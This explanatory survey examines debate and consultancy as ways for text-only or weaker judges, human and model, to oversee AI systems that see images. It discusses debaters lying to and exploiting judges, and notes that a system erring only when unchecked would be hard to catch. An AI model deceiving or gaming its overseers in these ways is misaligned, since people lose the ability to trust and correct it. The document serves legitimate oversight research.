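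## Debate before a judge who cannot see the image

A judge that sees only text can't tell which claims in a caption are false, but a model that receives the image may be able to point them out. Developers hope that when two such models debate, the judge can find the right answer from their arguments, even though it couldn't trust either model alone. Its success depends mostly on whether it can check any of the models' claims.

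### Revealing a digit pixel by pixel

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to debate so that people could supervise them on tasks too complicated to judge directly. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, telling the truth is the best strategy for both debaters, and training them to win should make them honest.

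Debate can also reduce a large question to a small one. Suppose two models count the people in a photograph of a crowd, and one gets 120 while the other gets 112. The judge asks both for their counts of the left half and the right half. Since the totals differ, the counts must differ for at least one half, and the debate moves there. After ten such splits, the debate is about a region roughly a thousandth the size of the picture. Irving and colleagues make this argument about counting prime numbers, where the judge does some addition and checks a single number at the end. With a photograph, the judge still has to see the last region, but not the rest of the picture.

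"AI Safety via Debate" (Irving et al., 2018) tested a simple version of debate on MNIST, which contains small pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels on its strokes. It was right 59.4% of the time with six such pixels and 48.2% with four. Two debaters saw the whole picture, and one had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Both named their digits at the start, then took turns revealing one pixel until the judge had four or six. The debater whose digit the judge scored higher won.

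The debaters were search programs that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. The liar could try all nine wrong digits on every picture and won if any of them succeeded. In a version that was harder for the honest debater, the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong digit out of the ten.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar names no digit | Honest wins, liar names a digit |
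|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The first two columns of percentages are the easiest to compare, because in both the judge chooses among all ten digits. Letting the debaters choose the pixels raised accuracy by 11.5 points with four pixels and by 15 with six. Most of the remaining gain came from requiring the liar to commit to a digit. If the liar claims an 8, for example, the honest debater can reveal the pixels that best separate the true digit from an 8.

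The successful lies were mostly about 8s and 9s. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, for example, was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues think this is because the debaters could reveal only pixels on the strokes, so an honest debater could not show that the picture was blank where an 8 would have ink.

### Comparing debate with a single adviser

Random pixels are a weak baseline because nobody chose them to help the judge. A more informative baseline would be consultancy, in which one agent picks both the answer and the pixels. The judge was also trained only on random pixels, so it was unprepared for pixels that a liar had selected.

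Later experimenters, in informally published work, ran a similar game that addressed both problems. They divided each image into 36 cells, showed the judge four of them, and counted how often the agent's own answer was right. When the judge had trained only on random cells, the agent named the right MNIST digit 90.4% of the time in consultancy and 95.3% in debate. On a version of MNIST with the simple average differences between digits removed, the gap was much larger, with 72.0% in consultancy and 93.3% in debate.

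They also averaged the same judge's verdicts over every possible set of four cells, without any debate. This gave 93.5% on the ordinary digits and 94.7% on the altered ones, about as good as debate. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping the agent from showing the rare combinations of cells that fool the judge. When they trained the judge on the cells that agents chose and told it the agent's answer, consultancy reached 94.4% on MNIST and the various forms of debate reached between 88% and 94%.

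These judges were tiny networks and the agents exchanged no arguments, so the findings may not carry over to language models. But the results suggest that debate's advantage over consultancy in such games arises largely because the judges have never learned how a self-interested agent picks evidence. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) mentions a follow-up to the pixel game in which Kovařík used debate to train an image classifier.

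### A cat, a dog and one pixel

Irving and colleagues also designed a game for people. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them has to lie about which it is. The judge, also a person, doesn't see the photograph. The players can say anything they like and can draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each player may reveal one pixel during the debate.

A single pixel is enough because a player can threaten to use it. Suppose Alice says a certain pixel is green. If that is false, Bob can reveal the pixel and win. If he doesn't, he is in effect admitting it is green. Alice can therefore make many claims about colours without revealing her own pixel.

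In the researchers' example, the photograph shows a cat. Alice draws a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't deny the colour, so he says the animal is a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle. Bob has to find another explanation, and the debate continues until they disagree about the colour of one particular pixel, which Alice reveals.

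Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew the game, and the honest player usually won. But they played only informally and reported no counts. The judge also relied a good deal on knowing what eyes and grass look like. A judge without that knowledge might accept Bob's explanation.

### Why a pixel is evidence and a description is not

Irving and colleagues warn that debate works only if the evidence the debaters reveal cannot be false. Their example is a coin flip the judge cannot see. The honest debater reports the result and the liar reports the opposite. However the coin lands, the judge hears one claim of heads and one of tails, and can't do better than guess.

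The same argument applies to descriptions of images, however long they are. Suppose two equally likely images, x and x′, have different answers to the same question, and let T(x) and T(x′) be the texts an honest debater writes about them. When the image is x, the honest debater writes T(x) and a skilled liar can write T(x′); when the image is x′, the honest debater writes T(x′) and the liar can write T(x). The judge reads the same two texts in both cases, so if it has no other way to tell the debaters apart, it is right half the time.

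A revealed pixel breaks this symmetry. A trusted program reports X(ℓ), the value at position ℓ, and the liar cannot make it report x′(ℓ) instead. The judge can then rule out every image with a different value at ℓ, whatever it thinks of the debaters, whereas a description lets the judge rule out an image only if it assumes something about the debater who wrote the description.

The judge doesn't need to see the image for debate to work, because a program that the debaters don't control could report facts about it, such as that the pixel at a given position is dark green. If a debater said the same thing, the judge would have only the debater's word for it. Quotations serve the same purpose in experiments where the judge cannot read the story being debated. The debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) quote evidence from the text, and Kenton and colleagues provided a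 tool that confirms whether a quoted passage appears in the article.

Checkable evidence can still mislead a judge when the debaters choose which evidence to show. In the MNIST game, the liar won 11.1% of the six-pixel games even though every pixel shown was real.

Testimony has some value in practice because actual debaters are less skilled than the liar in the argument. A model that misreads an image may contradict itself or describe a scene that makes no sense, while a model that sees it correctly may find it easier to give a detailed and consistent account. A text-only judge can use such differences, but they directly reflect only how well each debater argues, and they would probably shrink as models became better at inventing consistent scenes.

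### When the judge also has the image

Kenton and colleagues included one task with images in their comparison of debate, consultancy and direct answering. They took college-level problems with images from MMMU and kept the correct answer and one wrong option for each. The judge saw the image, as did the debaters and the consultant. Gemini 1.5 Pro played every role because it was their only model that accepted images. The judge was therefore not at a disadvantage in information or skill.

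Accuracy was significantly lower in consultancy than in debate or direct answering. Kenton and colleagues had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, which they acknowledge probably makes consultancy easy to beat. Debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). With 128 questions per task, an accuracy of around 70% has a margin of error of about eight points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

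They also studied cases in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have given on its own. On the image questions, that answer was right 71% of the time. When it was wrong, a judge that heard only a consultant usually accepted it, while a judge that also heard an opponent rejected it much more often. The opponent also persuaded the judge to reject some correct answers, and overall accuracy was roughly equal with and without an opponent.

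Their tasks in which the judge can't see the article are closer to judging without the image. On those tasks, every judge except the weakest was more accurate with debate than with consultancy or when answering without the article. But every judge did best when it read the article itself. If images work the same way, a judge that can process images should be given the image, and debate is a fallback for judges that can't.

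### Four sighted models and a text-only judge

Adhikari and Lapata did withhold the image from the judge. Their debaters were four 7-billion-parameter vision-language models: two versions of Molmo (here called Molmo-O and Molmo-D), LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. The judge was a text-only, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

The questions came from MMMU, MathVista (mathematical reasoning about images) and MME (yes/no questions on perception and general knowledge). All four models answered every question. Whenever two gave different answers, they debated for two rounds, each defending its own answer. Adhikari and Lapata chose this setup so that no model had to play a role. The judge received the question, an image description from each debater and the transcript. On multiple-choice questions, it could also pick an answer that neither debater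 had defended.

The consultancy matches used the same questions. The table shows how often each model's own answer was right on the disagreements, and how often the judge was right in that model's matches.

| Model | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |

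Debate beat consultancy for all four models, but by only 0.6 points for the strongest model. *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), the published version of the preprint, has the same figures for these matches.

### Winning and being right

Adhikari and Lapata also compared each model's *win rate*, the share of matches in which the judge chose its answer, with its accuracy. They call a model "deceptive" if it wins more often than it is right, and "evasive" if it fails to convince the judge of correct answers. The labels do not imply intent, because every model defends its own answer.

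In debate, a line fitted to the results came close to the ideal line, on which win rate equals accuracy. One exception was LLaVA-OneVision, which won less often on the benchmarks where it was more accurate. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL had a high win rate but low accuracy. No evasive models were found in either protocol.

Some of the difference follows from the rules. Only one debater can win a match, so two debaters' win rates add up to at most 100%. At most one can be right, and the accuracies in the table suggest that one was right in about 84% of matches. Debaters' win rates can therefore exceed their accuracy by at most about 8 points on average. Consultants have no such limit, because each could win every match.

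Debaters' win rates can equal their accuracies even if the judge often picks the wrong debater. Suppose one debater is right in 73% of matches and the other in the remaining 27%. A judge that chose the first debater in a random 73% of matches would give both debaters win rates equal to their accuracies, but it would be right only 0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 61% of the time. Always choosing the first debater would make it right 73% of the time.

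### What selecting disagreements does

The near doubling from 30.7% to 59.3% for Molmo-O compares the judge with the debater that was usually wrong. When Molmo-O disagreed with another model, the other model was right more than half the time, so the judge could improve greatly on Molmo-O's answers just by often siding with its opponent.

When two models give the same answer to a question, both are right or both are wrong, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from the questions on which they disagree. On MME's 2,374 questions, Qwen2.5-VL scored 82.9% and Molmo-O 70.1%, so Qwen2.5-VL got about 304 more right. They disagreed on 670 questions. Because these are yes/no questions, exactly one model was right each time, so Qwen2.5-VL was right on about 487 of them and Molmo-O on about 183.

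A judge that always sided with Qwen2.5-VL in these matches would have been right 73% of the time without reading the debate. Adhikari and Lapata found that both consultancy and debate made answers worse for pairs this unequal.

The same arithmetic for all six pairs and all three benchmarks gives an accuracy of about 52% for a judge that always sides with the model that scores better on the benchmark. The actual judge was right in about 59% of debates, so it seems to have added about seven points. That is a strict comparison, because the judge had no labelled questions from which to learn which model was better. However, the gain is much smaller than the table suggests for the weaker models, and it leaves room for improvement, because in about 84% of debates one of the debaters was right.

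Debating only the questions on which models disagree also leaves out the mistakes they share. Qwen2.5-VL answered about 406 MME questions wrongly, and Molmo-O gave the same wrong answer to about 223 of them, so more than half of Qwen2.5-VL's mistakes never reached the judge when the two debated. This seriously limits debate as a form of oversight, since models trained on similar data are likely to misread some images in the same way.

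### The judge's accuracy from the question alone

Some of the seven points may come from the judge's own knowledge. Neither version of the paper reports how often the judge is right when it sees only the question and answer options. This baseline matters especially for MMMU, because Brown and colleagues found that GPT-4o got about half of its multiple-choice questions right without the images. The best of the four debaters scored 46.8% on its version of MMMU with the images.

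The judge's only disadvantage compared with the debaters was that it could not see the image. It had more than four times as many parameters and, unlike the Molmo and LLaVA models, was trained to reason. On a chemistry problem where the picture adds little, it may have been the strongest model in the debate. Adhikari and Lapata found that debate added significant value on MMMU, where all the debaters did badly. The judge's own ability could explain that result as well as its learning from the arguments could.

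The preprint describes weaker models supervising stronger ones, while the published paper's abstract describes "blind" models supervising "sighted" ones. The second description fits the experiment better.

Three additional measurements would have shown where the gain came from: the judge's accuracy with only the question and options, then with the two image descriptions added, and then with the debate as well. If accuracy was already near 59% before the debate was added, the debate itself contributed little. The consultancy results hint at this, because the judge raised accuracy on Molmo-O's matches by nearly 16 points after hearing only from Molmo-O, which was wrong in most of them. Much of that improvement must have come from the judge's own knowledge or from flaws in Molmo-O's case.

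### How the rubric treats a fluent false description

The judge's prompt is a rubric that instructs it to list each debater's premises and rate each from 1 to 3 for relevance, acceptability and credibility. The judge then keeps only the premises with the top rating on all three, compares them with the same debater's image description, and decides which answer is more likely.

Under this rubric, a premise is acceptable if it fits common sense and does not conflict with the debater's other premises, and credible if it provides plenty of detail. None of these tests involves the image. The judge's prompt also includes the statement that debaters can include only premises they observe in the image, although nothing enforces this.

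Suppose one debater says the people with the SUV are in an underground garage, with a concrete ceiling partly in shadow. The other says they are in a driveway, with a white garage door behind them, a lawn on the left and a basketball hoop above the door. The second account is more detailed, is consistent and describes a more usual place to load a car. It should score at least as well on every criterion, even though it is false.

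Zou and colleagues found that even judges that can see the image tend to favour the more informative answer, and that plausible explanations made them accept more wrong answers. A text-only judge using this rubric is instructed to do something similar, with no image to check the answers against. The acceptability criterion also lets the language prior influence the judgement. Irving and colleagues raised a related concern about human judges, who may believe a false opening statement because it matches what they already think. In their pixel game, one revealed pixel could correct such a belief.

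One of the paper's sample judgments shows how the judge can mistake a debater's claim for independent evidence. The debate is about whether a picture contains fewer grey cars than small metallic minivans, and only the first debater mentions a tandem bicycle. The judge marks down the second debater's premises because the image description "doesn't mention the tandem bicycle", and gives the first debater top marks for credibility because the image "includes the tandem bicycle". The judge never saw the image and could only have learned about the bicycle from the first debater, so it used that debater's own claim to confirm the debater's honesty.

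In a sample debate about a map of hospital beds, one debater first said that Georgia was darker than New Jersey, then that New Jersey was darker, while defending the same answer. The other debater made the opposite change. A judge that looks for contradictions would penalise both but still not know which state was darker. A program that reported each state's colour could have settled the question.

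The Molmo models can also point to positions in the image, which Adhikari and Lapata describe as evidence for the judge. Coordinates would be useful to a judge who could check them against the image, but without it they are another detail that makes a claim look credible. Adhikari and Lapata concede that a model can follow the rules of the debate and still be plainly wrong, and that an eloquent model can mislead the judge with invented descriptions. They suggest giving the judge partial access to the image or finding better ways to tie arguments to visual evidence.

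### Training on the judge's reasoning

Adhikari and Lapata also trained vision-language models on the judge's verdicts. The judge model turned each verdict into a short explanation followed by an answer, and the vision-language models learned to produce that text from the image and question. The researchers tested each model on a benchmark that had contributed no training data.

The preprint covers two models and the published version four. The table gives the published accuracy over all three benchmarks.

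| Model | Before training | Trained on consultancy | Trained on debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 62.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.4 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.1 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 73.0 | 75.2 | 77.2 |

All four models improved after training on debates. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL had not taken part in the debates, so the training data seem to help models other than those that generated them.

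The overall figures depend heavily on MME, which supplies about 63% of the questions. The preprint gave each benchmark equal weight and reported a rise from 63.2% to 67.5% for LLaVA-OneVision. The published version weights each benchmark by its number of questions, and several of the model's underlying results also changed. With equal weights, the published results would give 68.3% after training on debates and 67.2% after training on consultancies. Debate's advantage over consultancy for this model thus fell from 2.5 points to 1.2. Training did not improve scores on every benchmark. Qwen2-VL's score on MathVista dropped from 56.7% to 53.0% after training on debates and to 47.6% after training on consultancies.

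The judge was right in about 59% of debates and about 53% of consultancies, yet training on the consultancy verdicts worked nearly as well as training on the debate verdicts for every model except LLaVA-1.5 (last two columns). The models may have gained mostly from practice at explaining an answer before giving it. Training them on explanations that the judge wrote from the question alone would test this.

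The judge model writes the training texts without the image, but its prompt tells it to write "as if you can see the image" and not to mention the debate. If a debater invented a detail and the judge accepted it, the detail appears in the training text as an observation. A vision-language model trained on many such texts could learn to report things that the image does not show, and accuracy on short answers would not reveal this.

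Few other systems give a model without the image such a central role. In *WISE*, several models discuss visual tasks. The "Solvers" that propose answers receive the image, but the "Reflectors" may not.

### Critics for judges that can check

The debates so far do not show why a second model helps in some experiments and not in others. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of logic puzzles about coloured grids. A strong model proposed a solution, and the same model, acting as a *critic*, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge, which could see the full problem and the proposed solution, then decided whether the solution was correct.

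They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. They scored the judge with *macro-F1*, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by accepting everything. The table shows the effect of adding a critic, in points.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
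| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 points less often and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Reducing wrong acceptances is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong solution rewards the mistake. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

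Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge at judging solutions, and the judge checked solutions much less often after a critique. The researchers caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

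Their judge could act on criticism because the judge could check it without trusting the critic, as with the revealed pixel. If a critic offers an input on which a program fails, the judge can work through the program with that input. If a critic says a proposed rule contradicts one of the example grids, the judge can look at the grid.

The critic has a large advantage over a judge who cannot see the image, which satisfies the first condition in most cases. But the judge cannot meet the second condition for any claim about the image, however carefully it reads. The five pairs don't show what happens when only one condition holds, because in each pair either both held or both failed. The closest evidence is the gain of about seven points by Adhikari and Lapata's judge, but the study lacked the baseline needed to show how much of that gain was due to the debaters.

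## What the experiments say about human overseers

Models judged most of the debates described so far, but researchers run such experiments mainly to learn about human overseers. The results may not carry over if people cope with missing evidence differently from models.

### The case for the analogy

The case for comparing human overseers to model judges is strongest when a judge fails only because it lacks information. If the texts do not show which expert is honest, a person who has only those texts cannot tell any better than a model can.

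The experimenter knows the right answer and can repeat the test easily. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from model judges for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

The argument applies less to how a judge interprets the text it has, because interpretation depends on background knowledge, suspicion and skill, which may differ greatly between a person and a model.

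### The share of the gap recovered

Suppose a judge is right 65% of the time after a debate. To interpret that number, one needs two more: the judge's accuracy with only the question, B, and its accuracy with the evidence in front of it, S. If P is its accuracy under the protocol, the share of the gap that the protocol recovers is

share = (P − B) / (S − B)

If the judge scores 45% alone (B), 85% with the image (S) and 65% with the protocol (P), the share is 20/40, or 50%. If the judge instead scored 62% alone and 92% with the image, the same 65% would be a share of only 10%. A negative share means the protocol misled the judge. A share above 100% is possible when the experts contribute skill as well as information.

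All three numbers should come from the same judge and comparable questions. A text-only model can't be tested with the image, so the experimenter can use a vision-language model as the judge and withhold the image, or estimate S with a sighted model of similar ability.

The share is also noisy, because it divides one difference by another. With 200 separate questions per condition, the 50% in the example has a margin of error of about 20 points. If B were 75%, S 85% and P 80%, the share would still be 50%, but the margin would be about 68 points, so the experiment could not distinguish a useless protocol from a perfect one.

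Guessable test questions cause this problem by raising B. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), two models lost only about 3% of their accuracy on POPE, a yes/no test of which objects are in a picture, when the researchers randomly deleted three quarters of the image features. This may be partly because the remaining features were enough, but a test whose scores change so little is poorly suited to measuring the effect of a debate.

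*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) recommends the unaided judge as a baseline and explains why high accuracy is not enough. Current language models are truthful enough that simply accepting their answers would beat most protocols, but it would provide no oversight. The paper proposes a second measure, the *agent score difference*, which compares how strongly the judge believes the true answer and the false answer after an agent has argued for each. The difference indicates whether training on the judge's verdicts would reward an agent for telling the truth.

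### People judging stories they have not read

The closest controlled experiments with people withhold a text instead of an image. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters, which the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. After each round, the judge gave the probability that each answer was right and chose whether to stop, with a small score penalty for every extra round.

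Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies, in which one person defended an answer chosen at random. The researchers did not test unaided judges, but in 91% of debates the judge's opening estimate was between 45 and 55%, so unaided accuracy was close to 50%. They estimated the ceiling on accuracy at about 92.5%, based on the debaters' ratings of whether the official answers were correct. By these figures, debate closed about 80% of the gap between unaided accuracy and the ceiling, and consultancy about 56%.

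Dishonest human consultants persuaded the judge 40% of the time. If consultants defended each side equally often, the honest ones must have succeeded about 88% of the time. Dishonest GPT-4 consultants succeeded only 13% of the time. With GPT-4 as the expert, judges were 80% accurate in consultancy and 78% accurate in debate, so a team that tested only GPT-4 would have seen no reason to add an opponent.

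Khan, Hughes and colleagues used similar questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), but had language models argue and gave the transcripts to both people and models to judge. They recruited 30 people and kept 21, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. The test phase produced 953 human judgements. People were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. For model judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%.

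People did better than the models at every stage, and the difference was largest in consultancy. Letting people question the debaters during the debate did not improve their accuracy. The human judges' confidence was informative, though. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy was 94%. An overseer could accept those verdicts and spend more effort on the rest.

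In both experiments, software confirmed which quotations came from the story, but a text-only judge of images usually has no such help. Khan and colleagues limit their findings to debates with this kind of verified evidence. Their results are good evidence about people who can check a few pieces of the hidden material, but weak evidence about people who receive only descriptions.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

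Overseers may also have the evidence but lack the knowledge or time to use it. In a *sandwiching* experiment, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, researchers choose a task that a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model, and the experts check the results only at the end.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version in which stored answers replaced the experts. Participants answered specialised exam questions from MMLU or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to consult. They could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant as they worked. On MMLU, people scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the assistant, which also scored 57.2% on its own. On the stories, people scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the assistant,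 which scored 59.2% on its own.

The people evidently contributed, partly by checking the assistant's claims. On the stories, they asked the assistant for a supporting quotation and then looked for it in the text. On MMLU, they reset the conversation and asked about each option separately to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. A text-only judge could also test a multimodal model for contradictions, but it couldn't check the model's evidence against the image.

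The gains are probably somewhat inflated. Bowman and colleagues dropped the best unaided performer from each of the two groups of five, because those two people already had the knowledge or speed that participants were supposed to lack. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer would never learn. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident, and their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy.

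### Which studies report all three numbers

The table applies the formula to these experiments. All figures are percentages.

| Judges and protocol | Unaided (B) | Protocol (P) | With evidence or expertise (S) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues: people, MMLU, chat | 57.2 | 75.4 | 90 | 55 |
| Bowman and colleagues: people, timed stories, chat | 48.6 | 76.8 | 93.5 | 63 |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*: people, consultancy | about 50 | 74 | 92.5 | 56 |
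| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*: people, debate | about 50 | 84 | 92.5 | 80 |
| Khan and colleagues: people, consultancy | 60 | 78 | 89 | 62 |
| Khan and colleagues: people, debate | 60 | 88 | 89 | 97 |
| Khan and colleagues: models, consultancy | 48 | 54 | 92.5 | 13 |
| Khan and colleagues: models, debate | 48 | 76 | 92.5 | 63 |

The researchers measured all three numbers themselves only in the last two rows. Every human value of S is an estimate or comes from other people's work. This matters most for the 97%, because Khan and colleagues took their value of S, 89%, from an earlier study and expected it to be too low for their questions. If people who could read the stories were always right, the share would fall from 97% to 70%.

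Kenton and colleagues also made all three measurements for model judges on their article tasks. The 2015 VQA study made all three for people answering questions about images, though with a caption instead of a debate. Adhikari and Lapata reported neither B nor S for their judge.

### Judges who already hold an opinion

The judges of the science-fiction stories had no reason to favour either answer, but real overseers usually have expectations. Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Each judge chose between two statements, read one debate, and then chose again.

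Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Even with debate, people did not do much better than a coin flip. The study reports no expert accuracy, but if experts were always right, debate would have recovered only 28% of the gap between the judges' initial accuracy and 100%. The debaters had no verified quotations, which may be one reason the gain was smaller than in the story experiments.

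Model judges gave mixed results. When not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the human judges did. Still, a researcher who tested only Claude Sonnet 4 would have reached the wrong conclusion about people.

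Overseers can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Among judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy and 9.9% after debate. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), evaluators are more likely to defer inappropriately to a system they think knows more than they do. Overseers who cannot see the image have an obvious reason to think the system knows more.

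### People who cannot see the image

Research on blind and low-vision people, who already rely on AI descriptions of images, gives the most direct human evidence about judging AI outputs without seeing the image. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu et al., 2024) asked 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people to rate answers to questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. The answers came from expert describers, GPT-4V and Gemini. Some sighted raters had the photograph and others did not, and some blind raters received a short description of it.

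Blind raters gave answers from all three sources an average plausibility of 0.84 out of 1. Sighted raters with the photograph found errors in Gemini's answers and so rated them well below the others. In a separate automatic comparison with stored answers, Gemini scored 46% and GPT-4V 68%, but the blind raters' plausibility scores did not reflect this difference.

Detail made blind raters trust an answer more, and expressions of uncertainty made them trust it less. They trusted Gemini's brief answers partly because those answers seldom mentioned that a photograph was blurry. Training a model on such ratings would reward it for concealing uncertainty, as the theory of partly informed evaluators predicts.

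Sighted people who were not shown the photograph did not produce the same results. Blind raters tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted raters did. An experiment that withholds images from sighted volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to the judgments of people who use such descriptions every day, and a text-only model may be a worse one.

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) had 20 blind or low-vision people use an app built on GPT-4o in their daily lives for two weeks. Participants rated its trustworthiness 3.76 out of 5 on average, although 22.2% of its answers to their questions were incorrect. The mismatch is smaller than these figures suggest, because the ratings also covered the app's initial descriptions, which were usually accurate. But only 26 of 446 ratings were 1 or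 2, and these typically came after the person had acted on the answer or asked someone who could see. In one case, the app said there was no mould on a piece of cheese, and a friend then found some.

### Comparing several descriptions

Blind or low-vision people judge image descriptions better when they can compare several. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked 15 blind or low-vision people to point out unreliable claims about nine images. For each image, participants received a single description, a list of nine descriptions from three models, or a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed.

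| | One description | List of nine | Summary of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Flagged claims that were wrong or unverifiable | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Flagged claims that were in fact sound | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Among the flags that the researchers could check against the image, 78% were justified with one description and 88% with the summary, so participants did not simply become more suspicious. However, nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one does, and the researchers did not report how many errors participants missed. When participants had several descriptions, they cited inconsistency for about 95% of their flags, so they would probably have missed any mistake that all three models made. Holding debates only when models disagree would also leave such shared mistakes undetected.

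### What the model judge brings with it

A text-only model is an unusual blind judge because it has read a vast number of descriptions of things it has never seen. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) calls what it learns from them visual priors. These priors help with photographs of kitchens and streets but would help far less with the output of a new kind of sensor that nobody has written about. Testing a text-only judge on everyday photographs may therefore make the overseer's position look easier than it is in the cases that matter most for oversight. But the judge may do worse than a person would on reports about ordinary camera footage, because the person has a lifetime of seeing to draw on.

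If the judge is also a weaker reasoner than the sighted model, the experts can raise its accuracy by explaining the chemistry in a question, but this gain doesn't measure how well the judge copes without the image. Adhikari and Lapata's judge was probably the stronger reasoner. Comparing the same judge with and without the image separates the effect of reasoning skill from the effect of seeing the image.

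### Checking the world instead of the text

The largest difference between the experiments and real oversight is that a real overseer can check the AI's output by other means. Chen, Iyer and Pavel describe how blind people retake a photograph from another angle, run it through several apps, feel the object or ask someone who can see. According to *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), exploring an image through layers of touch made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than reading captions did. Someone who oversees a garage camera can send a colleague to the garage, install a second sensor, or move a car and see whether the system reports it.

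Each of these checks, like a revealed pixel in a debate, gives the overseer evidence that does not depend on trusting the system. The experiments with text-only judges allow none of these checks, so they probably underestimate what overseers could achieve with them.

Random checks give a good estimate of how often common errors occur, but they usually miss rare ones. If a system writes 10,000 reports, one in a thousand is false, and the overseer verifies 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one false report is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. A system that errs only when nobody is likely to check would be even harder to catch.

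Overseers also have the fewest ways to check a system when they depend on it most. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), a blind participant caught a wrong measurement through prior knowledge of the subject rather than a warning from the system. The paper notes that people often use such a system because they have no other way to get the information.

### Experts who have not trained against the judge

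In most of these studies, the expert had little opportunity to learn which arguments mislead the judge. Khan and colleagues came closest to providing one by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model found most persuasive. Like the judge, that model had not read the story. As the arguments became more persuasive, the accuracy of the model judges rose in debate and fell in consultancy. Picking the best of 16 arguments optimizes for persuasiveness much less than thousands of training steps would, so these trends may not continue.

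Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker model as judge raised accuracy on mathematics. The debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A judge without the image would probably be easier to exploit, because it cannot check claims about the image the way a judge of mathematics can check the steps of a solution.

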